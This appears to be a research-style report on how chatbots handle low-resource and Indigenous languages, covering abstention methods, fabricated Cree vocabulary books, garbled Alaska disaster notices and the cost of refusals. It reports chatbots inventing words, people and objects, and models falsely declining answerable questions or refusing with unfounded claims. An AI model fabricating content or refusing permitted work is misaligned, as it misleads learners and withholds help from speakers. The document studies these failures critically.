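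6. Show the answer if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstain.

Compared with asking the models directly, the best score rose by 71.2% in Bengali and 20.1% in Swahili but fell by 24.6% in Yorùbá. Duwal attributes the drop to the translation program, which scored 13.8 on a variant of BLEU when translating English into Yorùbá, compared with 37.9 for Swahili. This is a serious limitation because the languages where answers most need checking usually have the worst translation.

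The gains are also less reliable than they look because the two scores measure different things. The score for direct questioning is the share of correct answers. The pipeline's score adds correct answers and correct abstentions, then multiplies the sum by coverage. A model that gets 25 out of 100 questions right under direct questioning scores 25%. If in the pipeline it answers 60 questions, gets 20 of those right and correctly declines 35 others, it scores 55% times 60%, or 33%. Its score rises by about a third, even though it gives fewer correct answers and two-thirds of its answers are wrong. Each test also had only 200 questions, and Duwal chose the thresholds that did best in the same runs, which tends to inflate the results.

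### Reading internal activations

A model's internal activity can contain information that is missing from its answers. As the model processes a question, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for thousands of answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small separate program to predict from the activations whether an answer is right.

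Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested hallucination detectors on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their detector uses the model's final layer as it produces the first token of its answer. On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu, while the detector's AUROC fell much less, from 79 to about 70. On questions about official languages, the AUROC was slightly higher in Urdu than in English. Detectors of this kind also did better than SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection suffers less because it is a simple yes-or-no decision, whereas writing an answer requires choosing repeatedly from a huge vocabulary.

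The advantage was smaller on harder material. On multiple-choice science questions, switching from English to Bengali cut accuracy by 31% and the detector's AUROC by 18%.

A detector that works equally well in two languages can still leave users with very different risks. Suppose it lets through 80% of correct answers and stops 70% of wrong ones in both English and Urdu. For 100 English questions about capitals, the user sees 62 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, a selective risk of 10%. For the same number in Urdu, the user sees 21 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, a selective risk of just over 50%, because the model makes far more errors in Urdu.

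A detector also needs training data from the right language. When Datta and colleagues trained one only on English answers and tested it on Urdu ones, its average AUROC for questions about capitals dropped from 80 to about 52, close to chance. Training on all five languages together recovered nearly all of the loss. But the training used about 2,000 labelled answers per topic in each language, more than most Indigenous language communities could easily supply.

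Without such training, the results are worse. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of confidence scores, reports one comparison with an AUROC of 77.6 in high-resource languages and 60.4 in low-resource ones. In another, it falls from 63.4 to 50.7, close to the chance level of 50, so the scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Activations can also show whether a model has understood the question, which may matter more than whether it knows the answer. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B school-level maths problems in ten languages. It solved 29.3% of them in Swahili, but 88% when the researchers placed the English meaning of each problem at the start of its working, so most of its failures came from not understanding the question.

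The team compared several ways of detecting these misunderstandings, and trained detectors worked best. Using one to decide which questions to translate into English raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 88%. That is close to the 89.4% they got by translating every question, though they translated only about a fifth of them. When a detector flags a likely misunderstanding, a system can therefore translate the question into English instead of declining to answer.

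Kang and Kim went further and trained the model to call a translator on its own. For a correct answer, it earned a slightly larger reward if it had requested a translation that was likely to help, and a slightly smaller one if the request was needless. The trained model also called the translator more often for harder questions in Yorùbá and Zulu, which were not in its training set. Asking the model whether it had understood the question worked much less well. On a scale where 100 means a perfect choice of when to translate, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 when asked and 70.5 after the training. Both teams assume that a competent translator exists, which is true for Swahili but not for Dinka.

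### Feedback in related languages

Feng and colleagues also tested a method in which the model reviews its own answer. The model first answers the question, then writes a paragraph of feedback on its answer in each of three languages related to the language of the question. The researchers chose these languages by comparing features such as ancestry, grammar, sounds and geography. Finally, the model uses the feedback to judge whether its answer is true or false, and abstains if it judges the answer false.

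This 2024 study was the first of abstention across languages. Existing methods, nearly all developed in English, did 8.4% worse on average in low-resource languages with Aya-13B. The new method beat the strongest of them in those languages by up to 9.2%, and by 4.9% on average. With GPT-4 on encyclopaedic questions, 67.8% of the new method's decisions in low-resource languages were correct. That figure was 63.1% with feedback in three randomly chosen languages and 61.7% with feedback in English, so the choice of related languages mattered. The reviews seemed to help most when they contradicted each other.

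The method narrowed the gap between languages but did not close it, since GPT-4 reached 78.5% in high-resource languages. The measure is also generous, because a model that would get 70 out of 100 questions wrong can make 70% correct decisions by declining all 100. The method depends on the model writing useful feedback in the related languages. That is more plausible for Kannada, whose relatives include Tamil and Telugu, than for Greenlandic, whose closest relatives are other Inuit languages with little digital text.

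A model's feedback can be wrong too, and wrong feedback can lead it to keep a bad answer or drop a good one. *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for deciding when to use the feedback. The method asks the model to judge its answer several times without feedback, and several times with feedback in each language. It then calculates how far the judgements without feedback are from an even split, and how far the feedback shifts them. If the judgements without feedback clearly lean one way, and feedback in any language shifts them no further than that, the method ignores the feedback. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote across all the judgements with feedback.

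CausalAbstain improved results only slightly. With GPT-4o on encyclopaedic questions in eight languages, the share of correct decisions rose from 72.5% with Feng and colleagues' method to 73.8%. On common-sense questions, it rose from 73% to 75.4%. CausalAbstain was not the best method for every model and test, and it needs many more model calls per question, which makes it expensive to run in a chatbot.

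### Declining questions it would have got right

Methods that make a model abstain more often usually also produce more false abstentions. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) measured both with maths problems in English, French and Greek. It used 313 solvable problems, which a model should answer, and 1,102 altered versions, which a model should decline because they lack a necessary fact or include a contradictory one.

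With an ordinary prompt, most of the six models seldom abstained. Even the two Qwen3 models, which abstained most, identified only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. When the prompt allowed the models to answer that a problem had no solution, all of them abstained far more. But the Gemma and Qwen models also wrongly labeled solvable problems as unsolvable more often in French and Greek than in English.

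Adapting a model to a language had a similar effect. When the prompt permitted abstention, Llama-Krikri-8B, a version of Meta's Llama adapted to Greek, correctly abstained on more unsolvable problems in Greek than in English. French-Alpaca, adapted to French, did the same in French. For both models, false abstentions also rose sharply in the language of adaptation. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that adaptation made the models more likely to abstain in that language whether or not a problem could be solved. A developer who published only the correct abstentions could present this as better judgement.

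Part of the gain from the prompt came from information the models already had. The researchers trained a detector to predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable. On unsolvable problems in English, Gemma's written answer agreed with the detector 27% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 76% of the time when the prompt allowed it to abstain. A single detector trained on all three languages did at least as well as separate detectors for each language, which fits Datta and colleagues' finding that training on pooled languages works where training on English alone does not.

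The study is indirect evidence about low-resource languages, because French and Greek both have far more digital text, and a problem without a solution is different from a question in a language the model can barely read. Still, it gives a good reason to ask for the false abstention rate in each language whenever someone claims to have taught a model to decline.

### What the tests leave out

Most research on abstention still concerns English. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trains models to abstain on questions about dates and the order of events, but only in English. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies activation patterns in two small models that researchers can strengthen or weaken to change how often the models abstain. It does not establish whether the same patterns exist in other languages.

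The studies that go beyond English use languages such as Bengali, Urdu, Kannada and Yorùbá, which all have newspapers, millions of speakers and a place in the standard test sets. None of these studies reports results for the methods above on a language like Zapotec or Cree. Performance could decline gradually as the amount of text shrinks, or a signal could disappear altogether, as Aya's stated confidence did.

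Many of the questions are translated from English, which can make models look better than they are. Du and colleagues tested models on the same reading-comprehension questions, translated by humans and by a language model. In Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation but only 6.2 points below with the machine translation. Du and colleagues suspect that machine translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for models. Models also appeared less overconfident on the machine-translated questions. Feng and colleagues' main tests used machine translations throughout, so speakers who phrase questions in their own way may see worse results.

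The main limitation of these tests is that they check whether an answer is correct but not whether the model can write intelligibly in the language. In a multiple-choice test, the model only picks an option, and in Datta and colleagues' tests the answer is often just a name. A system could have a low selective risk on such questions and still write Greenlandic that no Greenlander would recognise. The parent in Nuuk who asks about fever medicine needs the right dose in a sentence they can understand.

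A second model is a poor safeguard against this. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* found that model judges' scores for grammar and coherence in Bashkir correlated only modestly with native speakers' scores, between 0.33 and 0.46. For the correctness of the language, the correlation was 0.16, too weak to rule out chance. Researchers also seldom study the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention model judges, but only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, usually with a single judge.

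A model's output can be checked against a list of known forms. *CWoMP* (2026) does this for GlossLM, a model that labels each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical role, as linguists do when they document a language. Across seven languages, about 4% of its labels were absent from the training data. In Gitksan, an Indigenous language of British Columbia with only a handful of training sentences, the figure was 45%. Some of those labels may be correct, since such a small list is bound to be incomplete, but the increase is a clear sign that models can invent many more labels when training data is scarce.

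A rule-based program can test whether a whole word follows the language's grammar. According to the Bashkir study, Isangulov and colleagues had earlier connected such a program to a language model and raised a translation system's BLEU score from 16.1 to 25.7 without retraining it. A later version of the program recognised 174 of 250 test forms, so a chatbot that treated every unrecognised form as an invention would have rejected the other 76.

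## What harm do invented words and cultural claims do?

Most chatbots have no grammar program to check their output, so the words they invent reach the user. A fluent speaker will usually notice and give up on the answer, but someone who can't read the language may study the words, print them or sell them.

### The vocabulary books

In 2024, Amazon was selling a series of vocabulary books for Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other Indigenous languages. They had near-identical covers and cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. The Plains Cree volumes were credited to Thomas Bear, described as a distinguished language expert who ran workshops and seminars. *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* reports that journalists at the Canadian broadcaster APTN found no trace of such a person, and that a search for one volume's ISBN returned nothing.

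APTN showed sample text from the volume on adjectives to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation. He saw within seconds that something was wrong. The book translated *nikan*, which means "in the front", as "all", and it contained words he did not recognise, such as *kostaw*. Lewis had never heard of Thomas Bear, though the circle of Plains Cree instructors is small.

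The linguist Antti Arppe, who works on Cree language technology at the University of Alberta, checked some of the book's Plains Cree entries in a technical report, *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024). Five of the eight verbs he checked were entirely wrong. The book translated *itêw*, "speaks to someone", as "be", and *niteh*, "my heart", as "want". Two more had related meanings, such as a verb for "run" translated as "come", and one was more or less correct. Three of the seven nouns were also entirely wrong. The book translated *amisk*, "beaver", as "time", *êkwa*, "and", as "thing", and a misspelt word for a strand of hair as "sir". The other four nouns were right or nearly so.

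Fifteen entries are a small sample, and Arppe labelled the report work in progress. But the pattern helps to explain why a beginner might trust such a book. Anyone who knows that *nâpêw* means "man" will find it listed correctly and have no reason to doubt the entry for "beaver".

The book's example sentences also followed English grammar. Cree marks the subject inside the verb, so "I have" can be a single word, *nitayâwâw*, but the book put a separate word for "I" in front of an uninflected stem. A learner who studied these sentences would pick up English grammar with Cree-looking words in it.

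Arppe feared that someone had copied his laboratory's dictionary and recombined the entries. He found no sign of direct copying, and remembered that ChatGPT tends to produce an answer whether or not it has the information. So he asked the free version, apparently GPT-4o mini, for lists of common Cree words, and the results resembled the books. The lists gave different meanings for the same words.

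| Word supplied | First list of verbs | Second list of verbs | List of adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| mīcisow | eat | eat | good |
| nīhithaw | sleep | sleep | happy |
| kīhkīw | sing | sing | big |
| pākwāhk | run | play | – |
| mīhkwā | play | come | – |

In its first list, ChatGPT translated *mīcisow* as "eat", which is close to the real meaning, given by Arppe as "has a meal". In a later list, it contradicted that translation by using the word in a sentence that it translated as "The river is good".

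The request for adjectives also contained a false premise. Lewis told APTN News that adjectives don't fully exist in Cree, which is built around verbs and expresses whole sentences in single words. A teacher who was asked for ten Cree adjectives would explain this and then show how Cree speakers say that something is red or big. ChatGPT supplied ten adjectives with example sentences, without mentioning the problem. The book that Lewis examined, *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, is based on the same false premise.

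ChatGPT held back once, when Arppe asked for the thousand most common nouns. It gave him ten because, it said, the full list would be very long, and it gave no sign that it might not know the words.

These results date from 2024 and come from a small, cheap model. A leading model of late 2026 might well produce better Cree, or point out the problem with adjectives. Repeating the test would take an afternoon and the help of a Cree speaker. Until someone publishes new results, Arppe's lists mainly show what a publisher could get for free in 2024.

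They also don't prove that a chatbot wrote the books. Arppe inferred this from the resemblance. APTN ran the introduction through three programs meant to detect AI writing, and all three rated it 100% AI-generated, but such programs make mistakes. The evidence for fraud is stronger than the evidence for AI use, because the named author is false whether or not the seller used AI.

After APTN contacted Amazon, the company removed the adjectives book and several other titles, but a handful of similar ones stayed on sale. An Ojibwe series published under the name Noah Whitecloud became unavailable after complaints on social media, then reappeared under new listings. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, but this rule does little to stop people who are already lying about who the author is.

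If chatbots had declined to make such lists, the seller would have lost an easy source of material. That would make this kind of fraud harder, but people can also produce nonsense in a language without a chatbot.

### The Alaska disaster notices

In September 2022, the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded the west coast of Alaska. FEMA, the US government's disaster agency, paid Accent on Languages, a company based in California, to translate information about aid into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. In the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, at least half the population, about 10,000 people, learn Yup'ik before English. Julia Jimmie, a translator at the public radio station KYUK, could not understand the Yup'ik documents, and neither could the other speakers the station consulted.

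In KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023), the linguist Gary Holton, who spent 20 years documenting Alaska Native languages, explained that someone had lifted whole phrases in some of the text from a 1940s Soviet collection of language and folklore from the Russian Far East. The translation rendered "State News Desk" as "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". At least one of the Iñupiaq documents was in the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't understand it either.

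The notices have since become a standard example of AI failure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), which the First Peoples' Cultural Council of British Columbia and the Endangered Languages Project wrote with Pine, describes them as "believed to be AI-translated". But the KYUK investigation it cites established that someone copied phrases from old texts, and does not mention machine translation. The company's chief executive declined to explain how the mistakes happened, so a machine may have been involved. It was not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, after staff of Alaska's congressional delegation had received one of the faulty documents in October.

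Even so, the case is good evidence of how unreadable text affects the people who receive it, whoever or whatever produced it. Tara Sweeney, a former US assistant secretary for Indian affairs whose great-grandfather helped develop the Iñupiaq alphabet, said the government was denying people services when they needed them most. But Jeremy Zidek, a state emergency official, said the documents had caused no delays or problems, since people could also register in person, online or by phone, and many residents are bilingual, according to Peninsula Clarion's *FEMA fires group for nonsensical Alaska Native translations*. FEMA had by then approved about 1,300 people for aid, but that figure can't settle the disagreement because it leaves out anyone who read the notice, gave up and never applied.

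The insult is much better documented. Sweeney's mother was beaten at school for speaking her language, and Sweeney told the Associated Press that she could not describe her feelings on seeing the same government hand out gibberish in that language's name (Anchorage Daily News, *FEMA aid applications after destructive storm came with bizarre mistranslations*, 2023). Jimmie told High Country News that she concluded from the jumbled text that someone must have thought "that nobody spoke or understood our language anymore" (*Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?*).

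FEMA paid a modest $27,800 for the translations and says the company reimbursed it. The agency also had to hire an Alaskan firm to continue the work, and in September 2023 it learned that it was under a civil rights investigation, according to KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation* (2023). One FEMA spokesman was suspicious from the start because the Iñupiaq looked like hieroglyphics to him, but he could not read either language. The agency could have avoided most of the trouble by showing the drafts to one speaker of each language.

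AI may be used for translation in later disasters. In October 2025, after Typhoon Halong displaced more than 1,500 people in the same region, a Minneapolis company called Prisma International advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translators. Annie Rosenthal, who investigated the company for *High Country News*, said that it uses AI and human translators together and that FEMA would not say whether it was working with the company (Smiley, 2025, *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages*). Using both could work well if the human translators approve the final text. But a language model is likely to produce text that looks more convincing than scrambled Soviet folklore, so an official who can't read Yup'ik would have even less reason to suspect an error.

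### How invented text reaches the next model

Text posted online can end up as training data. Small editions of Wikipedia are especially exposed, because anyone can add articles and developers routinely train models on them. An outsider with a translation program can easily write more than all the native speakers combined. *The Ethical Question* (Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 7 of the 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the circumpolar North had native speakers among their authors.

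Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that volunteers working on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences in the Inuktitut edition contained machine-translated passages. If even the lowest estimate is right, machine text is a large part of what a model would learn from.

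The same amount of machine-written text makes up a larger share of what is available in a language with little text. South Sámi has 300 to 500 speakers in Norway and Sweden, and the text collection that Wiechetek and colleagues describe contains about 2 million words. If someone published 5,000 machine-written articles of 200 words each in South Sámi, they would add 1 million words, and a third of the combined text would be machine-written. The same million words would equal less than 0.04% of the 2.7 billion words available in Icelandic and 0.005% of the 20 billion in Norwegian.

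Suppose a rare South Sámi word occurs 20 times in the human text. The model that wrote the articles never learned the word and instead uses an invented form about once every 5,000 words, so the new articles contain the invented form 200 times. If another model is trained on the whole collection, its training text contains the invented form ten times as often as the real word, and it will probably use the invented form. If that model then writes another million words and uses the invented form at the same rate, the count rises to 400.

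Speakers would find it very hard to reverse this by writing more. They would have to write 7 million more words to bring the first million machine-written words down to a tenth of the total. That is more than three times everything now in the collection, or 14,000 words from each of 500 speakers.

Human-written text also has this problem. Wiechetek and colleagues found that 13.4% of the sentences in the South Sámi collection contain a form that is not a word. Most of the writers learned the language at school, with only a few hours of teaching a week. To say "I have red trousers", a good speaker says something closer to "mine are red trousers", but many writers translate the Norwegian or Swedish sentence word for word, using a verb that means "own". A model trained on their text would learn the word-for-word version as normal and repeat it, and later models would learn from that output. Good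 text usually outnumbers bad text in English, but that may not be true in South Sámi.

Developers could break the loop by leaving machine-generated text out of their training data. In a major language, they can discard anything doubtful and still have enough text. In South Sámi, they would need someone who can tell machine-generated text from human writing, because discarding too much would leave them with almost nothing. Spell-checkers and grammar programs built on rules that linguists wrote can help sort the text, as long as native speakers have checked the programs first.

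Machine text has entered small Wikipedias, and developers train on Wikipedia, but researchers haven't shown that later models get worse as a result. Wiechetek and colleagues argue that they will, but don't test this by training one model with the machine text and one without it. The prediction is plausible for the smallest languages, where even a little machine text can be a large share of the training data. The size of the effect would depend on how much of this text developers filter out, which they seldom disclose.

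The Greenlandic Wikipedia has already closed. A member of Wikimedia's language committee announced the decision on 12 September 2025, in a statement reproduced on the discussion page *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Over two decades, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed, and most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from early experiments with Greenlandic machine translation and some from newer tools such as Google Translate. The one active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete it. The committee decided that having no Greenlandic Wikipedia was better than keeping one filled with machine text that hardly any speakers were writing for. It cited the risk of harm to the language, but also the lack of users and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland.

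### Invented people, objects and absences

False claims about Indigenous peoples also appear in languages that models write well. The clearest figures come from Brazil, in *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais* (Silva, 2025), a study for the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana. In September and October 2025, Tarcízio Silva tested seven chatbots in Portuguese, putting each request to each chatbot five times. The chatbots included ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two Brazilian services.

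The first request was for one musical artist from each Brazilian state, for use in a secondary school lesson. At least one error appeared in 77% of the answers. The figure rose to 87.5% when the request specified Black artists and to 98% when it specified Indigenous artists. A shorter version for the public, Alana's *O algoritmo que discrimina* (2026), gives the last figure as 100%, although the full study reports one answer with no explicit error.

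These percentages make the chatbots look worse than they are, because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. Brazil has 26 states, so if each entry had only a 5% chance of being wrong, about three lists in four would still contain an error. The breakdown by region is more informative, since each part of the list is shorter. Errors appeared in 71% to 83% of the regional parts of the Indigenous lists. In the general lists, the figure for the Southeast, which includes São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, was 37%. Silva also counted ambiguous entries as correct, such as an artist listed under a state where he had once lived.

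Some errors are easy to see, as when Meta AI named Daiara Tukano as an Indigenous musician from Tocantins but described her in the same entry as a visual artist and teacher. Other requests produced things that don't exist. When Silva asked for objects from Afro-Brazilian culture to use in a mathematics lesson, the Brazilian service Amazônia IA described the "clown's pineapple", a traditional straw toy whose symmetry would help to teach geometry, which Silva lists as non-existent. A teacher could easily build a lesson around it because the description fits the request.

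The 98% also includes answers in which the chatbot said it could find no artists. In 29% of the Indigenous lists, it said this about most of the states in the North, and the figure was the same for the South. This never happened with the general request. Silva counts these answers as errors, just like invented musicians, because they may lead people to believe that there are no such artists. The Nigerian test also scored declining to answer the same as inventing a name.

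Silva's objection does apply to the way some of the chatbots declined. Amazônia IA's stated reason for not completing the list was that not every state has recognised Indigenous artists. That is a claim about Brazil, made without good grounds. "I don't have reliable information about Indigenous musicians in Amapá" would have prompted the teacher to look elsewhere without suggesting there was nothing to find.

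Repeating the same few examples can mislead pupils even when every answer is true. Silva asked for a lesson plan on future careers that included an example of a Brazilian professional. The 35 answers to this general request named 23 different people. When the request specified an Indigenous professional, the answers named only eight. ChatGPT and Gemini both suggested Sônia Guajajara, the minister for Indigenous peoples, who is a reasonable choice for any one lesson. But a pupil who sees the same few people every time may conclude that Indigenous Brazilians rarely have careers outside politics.

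These answers are likely to matter in schools. Brazilian law has required schools to teach Indigenous history and culture since 2008, so teachers have a good reason to make requests like Silva's. Alana cites a 2024 survey which found that 43% of teachers use generative AI to prepare material and 70% of upper secondary students use it for school research. Only 19% of the students who use it have had guidance from a teacher. None of the seven chatbots warned that its answers might be unsuitable for school use, and some encouraged it.

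The tests are now a year old, and several of the companies have released new versions since, but the problem persists. In October 2026, Peters (2026) reported in *IA prefere inventar respostas a admitir que não sabe* on research that found models still fall back on the references of dominant cultures and misread local contexts.

Invented customs and stories are much less well documented than invented people and objects, perhaps because they are harder to check. A search for a musician's name soon shows whether the person exists. Someone checking a claim about how a village holds its weddings has to ask people there, who may disagree. The nearest documented case is the Alaskan one, where Holton compared the notices to scrambling someone's folktales and their great-grandmother's memories into a collage.

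### Has anyone measured what learners absorb?

People who teach these languages worry most about beginners. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the Ojibwe verb book and at first thought it looked like a good resource. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she told Becking that learners would later have to unlearn the errors, and that some would be hurt and discouraged when they tried to use what they had studied. Residential schools punished many learners' parents or grandparents for speaking the language, so being corrected by an elder may hurt more than a bad mark in a French class.

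Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. McLeod-Shabogesic and Lewis describe what they fear, but neither they nor Arppe identify a learner who absorbed a false word. It is unclear how many people bought the books. The Plains Cree adjectives book had three reviews when APTN looked, all calling it a scam. Researchers have scored AI language lessons for accuracy, as in the African tutoring study, but those scores don't measure what students remember.

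An experiment could measure the harm to learners. Researchers could give one group of beginners a word list from a chatbot and another group a list that speakers had checked, test both groups a few weeks later, correct their errors, and test them again. The second test matters more because it would show whether false words keep coming back after correction, which would make the damage lasting. If learners drop a false word as soon as a teacher corrects it, the damage is small wherever there are teachers. The study would have to teach some people errors on purpose, which would be hard to justify in an endangered language, so it might be better to start with an artificial one.

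Finding and correcting errors takes people's time, a demonstrated harm that nobody has measured. Arppe, Lewis and McLeod-Shabogesic all spent time on the books, and the administrator of the Greenlandic Wikipedia spent time deleting articles. A chatbot can produce a page of false Cree in seconds, but a person who knows Cree has to check it entry by entry. Checking also takes time from the same few people researchers need to evaluate models.

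The case against guessing is strongest when the reader can't check the answer or when the text will be shared with others. A Yup'ik speaker who gets a garbled reply loses a few minutes, but a learner may keep the error for years, and an agency or website can pass it on to thousands of people. A chatbot usually can't tell who is asking, but the request often contains a clue. For example, people who ask for the ten most common verbs in a language, with English translations, probably don't speak it.

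## What do speakers lose when a system declines?

A chatbot that refuses to write Cree word lists for a dishonest publisher may also refuse to answer a Cree speaker's question about a prescription, and the speaker would have to ask again in English. Many Indigenous people have always had to use somebody else's language in clinics, courts and schools, and they have to do the same with a chatbot that declines to answer in their own.

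### An equal claim

Moisés Hilario López made this case to Mexico's deputies in a speech in Mixtec on 14 September 2026. He described children who hide their language to avoid mockery and migrants to the cities who are pressured to be ashamed of how they speak. If AI can learn English, French and German, he asked, "why don't they teach it Mixtec?" Saldaña and Méndez report that he blamed a lack of political will, not of technology. They also report that the hall looked half empty and most of the deputies present paid no attention.

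López was at least half right about political will. A government can pay people to record and write more Mixtec, though no law can make a model learn from text that doesn't exist. He wanted the state to fund his proposed archives and AI training, make platforms detect and punish hatred of Indigenous-language speakers, and finance artisans, creators and teachers who pass on their knowledge in their own languages.

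A Spanish speaker who asks a chatbot about a tax form doesn't have to explain why they want the answer in Spanish, and a Mixtec speaker shouldn't have to either. Poor performance explains a refusal in Mixtec, but the treatment is still unequal, since performance is poor partly because governments and companies invested in other languages. In the lecture that INAH summarised, Manuel Mager Hois described a language as surviving digitally when people can use current technology to write, teach and translate it and to produce knowledge in it, without cutting it off from the communities that give it meaning.

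### Who pays for a refusal

When a system applies the same refusal rule to every speaker of a language, people who speak only that language lose much more than bilingual speakers do. A bilingual Mixtec speaker can switch to Spanish, losing some time and perhaps some dignity. Someone who speaks only Mixtec loses the answer or has to find a relative to interpret, which is awkward when the question is about a pregnancy or a violent husband.

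What a person would do if the system declined affects how reliable an answer has to be before it is worth giving. Let *b* be the benefit of a right answer, *h* the harm of a wrong one, *p* the chance that the answer is right, and *a* the value of what the person would do instead. On average, answering does more good than declining when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *a*, or when *p* is greater than (*a* + *h*) / (*b* + *h*).

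Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth −10. For someone with no other source of help, the value of the alternative, *a*, is zero, so the model should answer if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. For someone who could get an answer worth 8 by asking in Spanish, the chance has to exceed 90%. A model that is right 70% of the time should therefore answer the first person and suggest that the second ask in Spanish. If a wrong answer is worth −90, as it might be for a question about a child's dose of medicine, the model should answer even the first person only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

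The numbers are invented, and a chatbot can seldom identify which of the two people is asking. Someone who reads only Mixtec also can't compare the dose with the Spanish leaflet in the box. They would notice garbled Mixtec at once, but they would not notice a wrong number in a fluent sentence. This weakens the case for answering, because the people most harmed by refusals are also the most harmed by undetected errors. The case for attempting an answer is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm or are easy to see.

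### When no doctor is on the line

The best evidence that an imperfect system can help comes from Rwanda, where community health workers treat common illnesses and decide whom to refer. They have limited clinical training and follow a fixed decision tree, which was recently put into a phone app. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for a field study there, notes that the tree may work badly for unusual cases.

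*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams et al., 2026) collected 5,609 questions that 101 health workers had recorded in Kinyarwanda, each describing a typical patient. Rwandan doctors and nurses answered them, as did five language models. The clinicians stood in for a remote advice service that the health workers didn't have. Experts then scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including whether they left out anything important and whether they fitted local conditions.

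In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53, both well above the clinicians. On 105 questions asked in Kinyarwanda, four of the five models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower than in English and still beat the clinicians. Meditron-70B produced nothing usable. Declining every question in Kinyarwanda would have withheld four models' good answers, while answering every question would have sent Meditron's output to health workers. An answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent, compared with $3.80 from a nurse and $5.43 from a doctor, though the study's consulting fees probably inflated the clinicians' prices.

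The comparison with clinicians favors the models. The experts seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the doctors wrote short ones. Doctors scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. Linguists also corrected the transcripts of the recordings before the models received them, whereas a health worker in a village would have to rely on uncorrected speech recognition. Nobody in this study treated a patient on a model's advice. Still, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results make it hard to defend a general rule of declining medical questions in Kinyarwanda.

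Kinyarwanda is a national language with millions of speakers, so the results can't be assumed to apply to Mixtec. But they show how much a developer can lose by treating all low-resource languages alike. In a language that a model handles this well, most refusals would be false abstentions.

### What people ask for

In *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 811 speakers of 70 regional languages about six kinds of tool. With the ratings converted to a scale from 0 (everyone called the tool unimportant) to 1 (everyone called it very important), tools for finding information scored highest at 0.86, followed by machine translation at 0.77. Digital assistants scored lowest at 0.66, still close to "important".

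Respondents most often wanted translation from their regional language into Indonesian, followed by translation in the other direction. This is encouraging because language models are usually better at reading a low-resource language than at writing it. A system could meet the most common request without writing in the regional language, so it would not risk inventing words in that language.

The 196 speakers of threatened languages rated every tool 4% to 9% above the average, but the 17 speakers of moribund languages, which are close to disappearing, rated five of the six tools 14% to 35% below it. The exception was finding information, which they valued about as much as everyone else did. Seventeen people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that speakers of the most endangered languages want this technology most.

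The survey also missed most of the people whom the argument about refusals concerns. Al Kautsar and colleagues distributed it online through universities, teachers, journalists and language groups. More than four-fifths of respondents had a university education, and nearly all used a computer or phone every day. An elderly farmer who speaks only a regional language would probably never have seen the form.

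One response to worries about errors is that adults know chatbots make mistakes and can decide for themselves, and the Indonesian survey partly supports this. About 87% of respondents knew that such tools can be wrong, but only 46% regularly checked the answers. Among those who regularly checked, 48.3% had asked about health, compared with 19.5% of those who didn't. Still, about one in ten of all respondents had asked a health question and did not regularly check the answers. These figures concern language tools in general, and checking would be harder in a regional language with few other sources.

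Trials of farming advice suggest how people use a system they only partly trust. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that reports on soil conditions to farms in Pakistan. One worker trusted it "a little bit" because it had mentioned local planting times. Users complained that it ignored the crop's growth stage, but still found it useful. The worker's reason for trusting it is a little worrying, since an invented local detail could have had the same effect.

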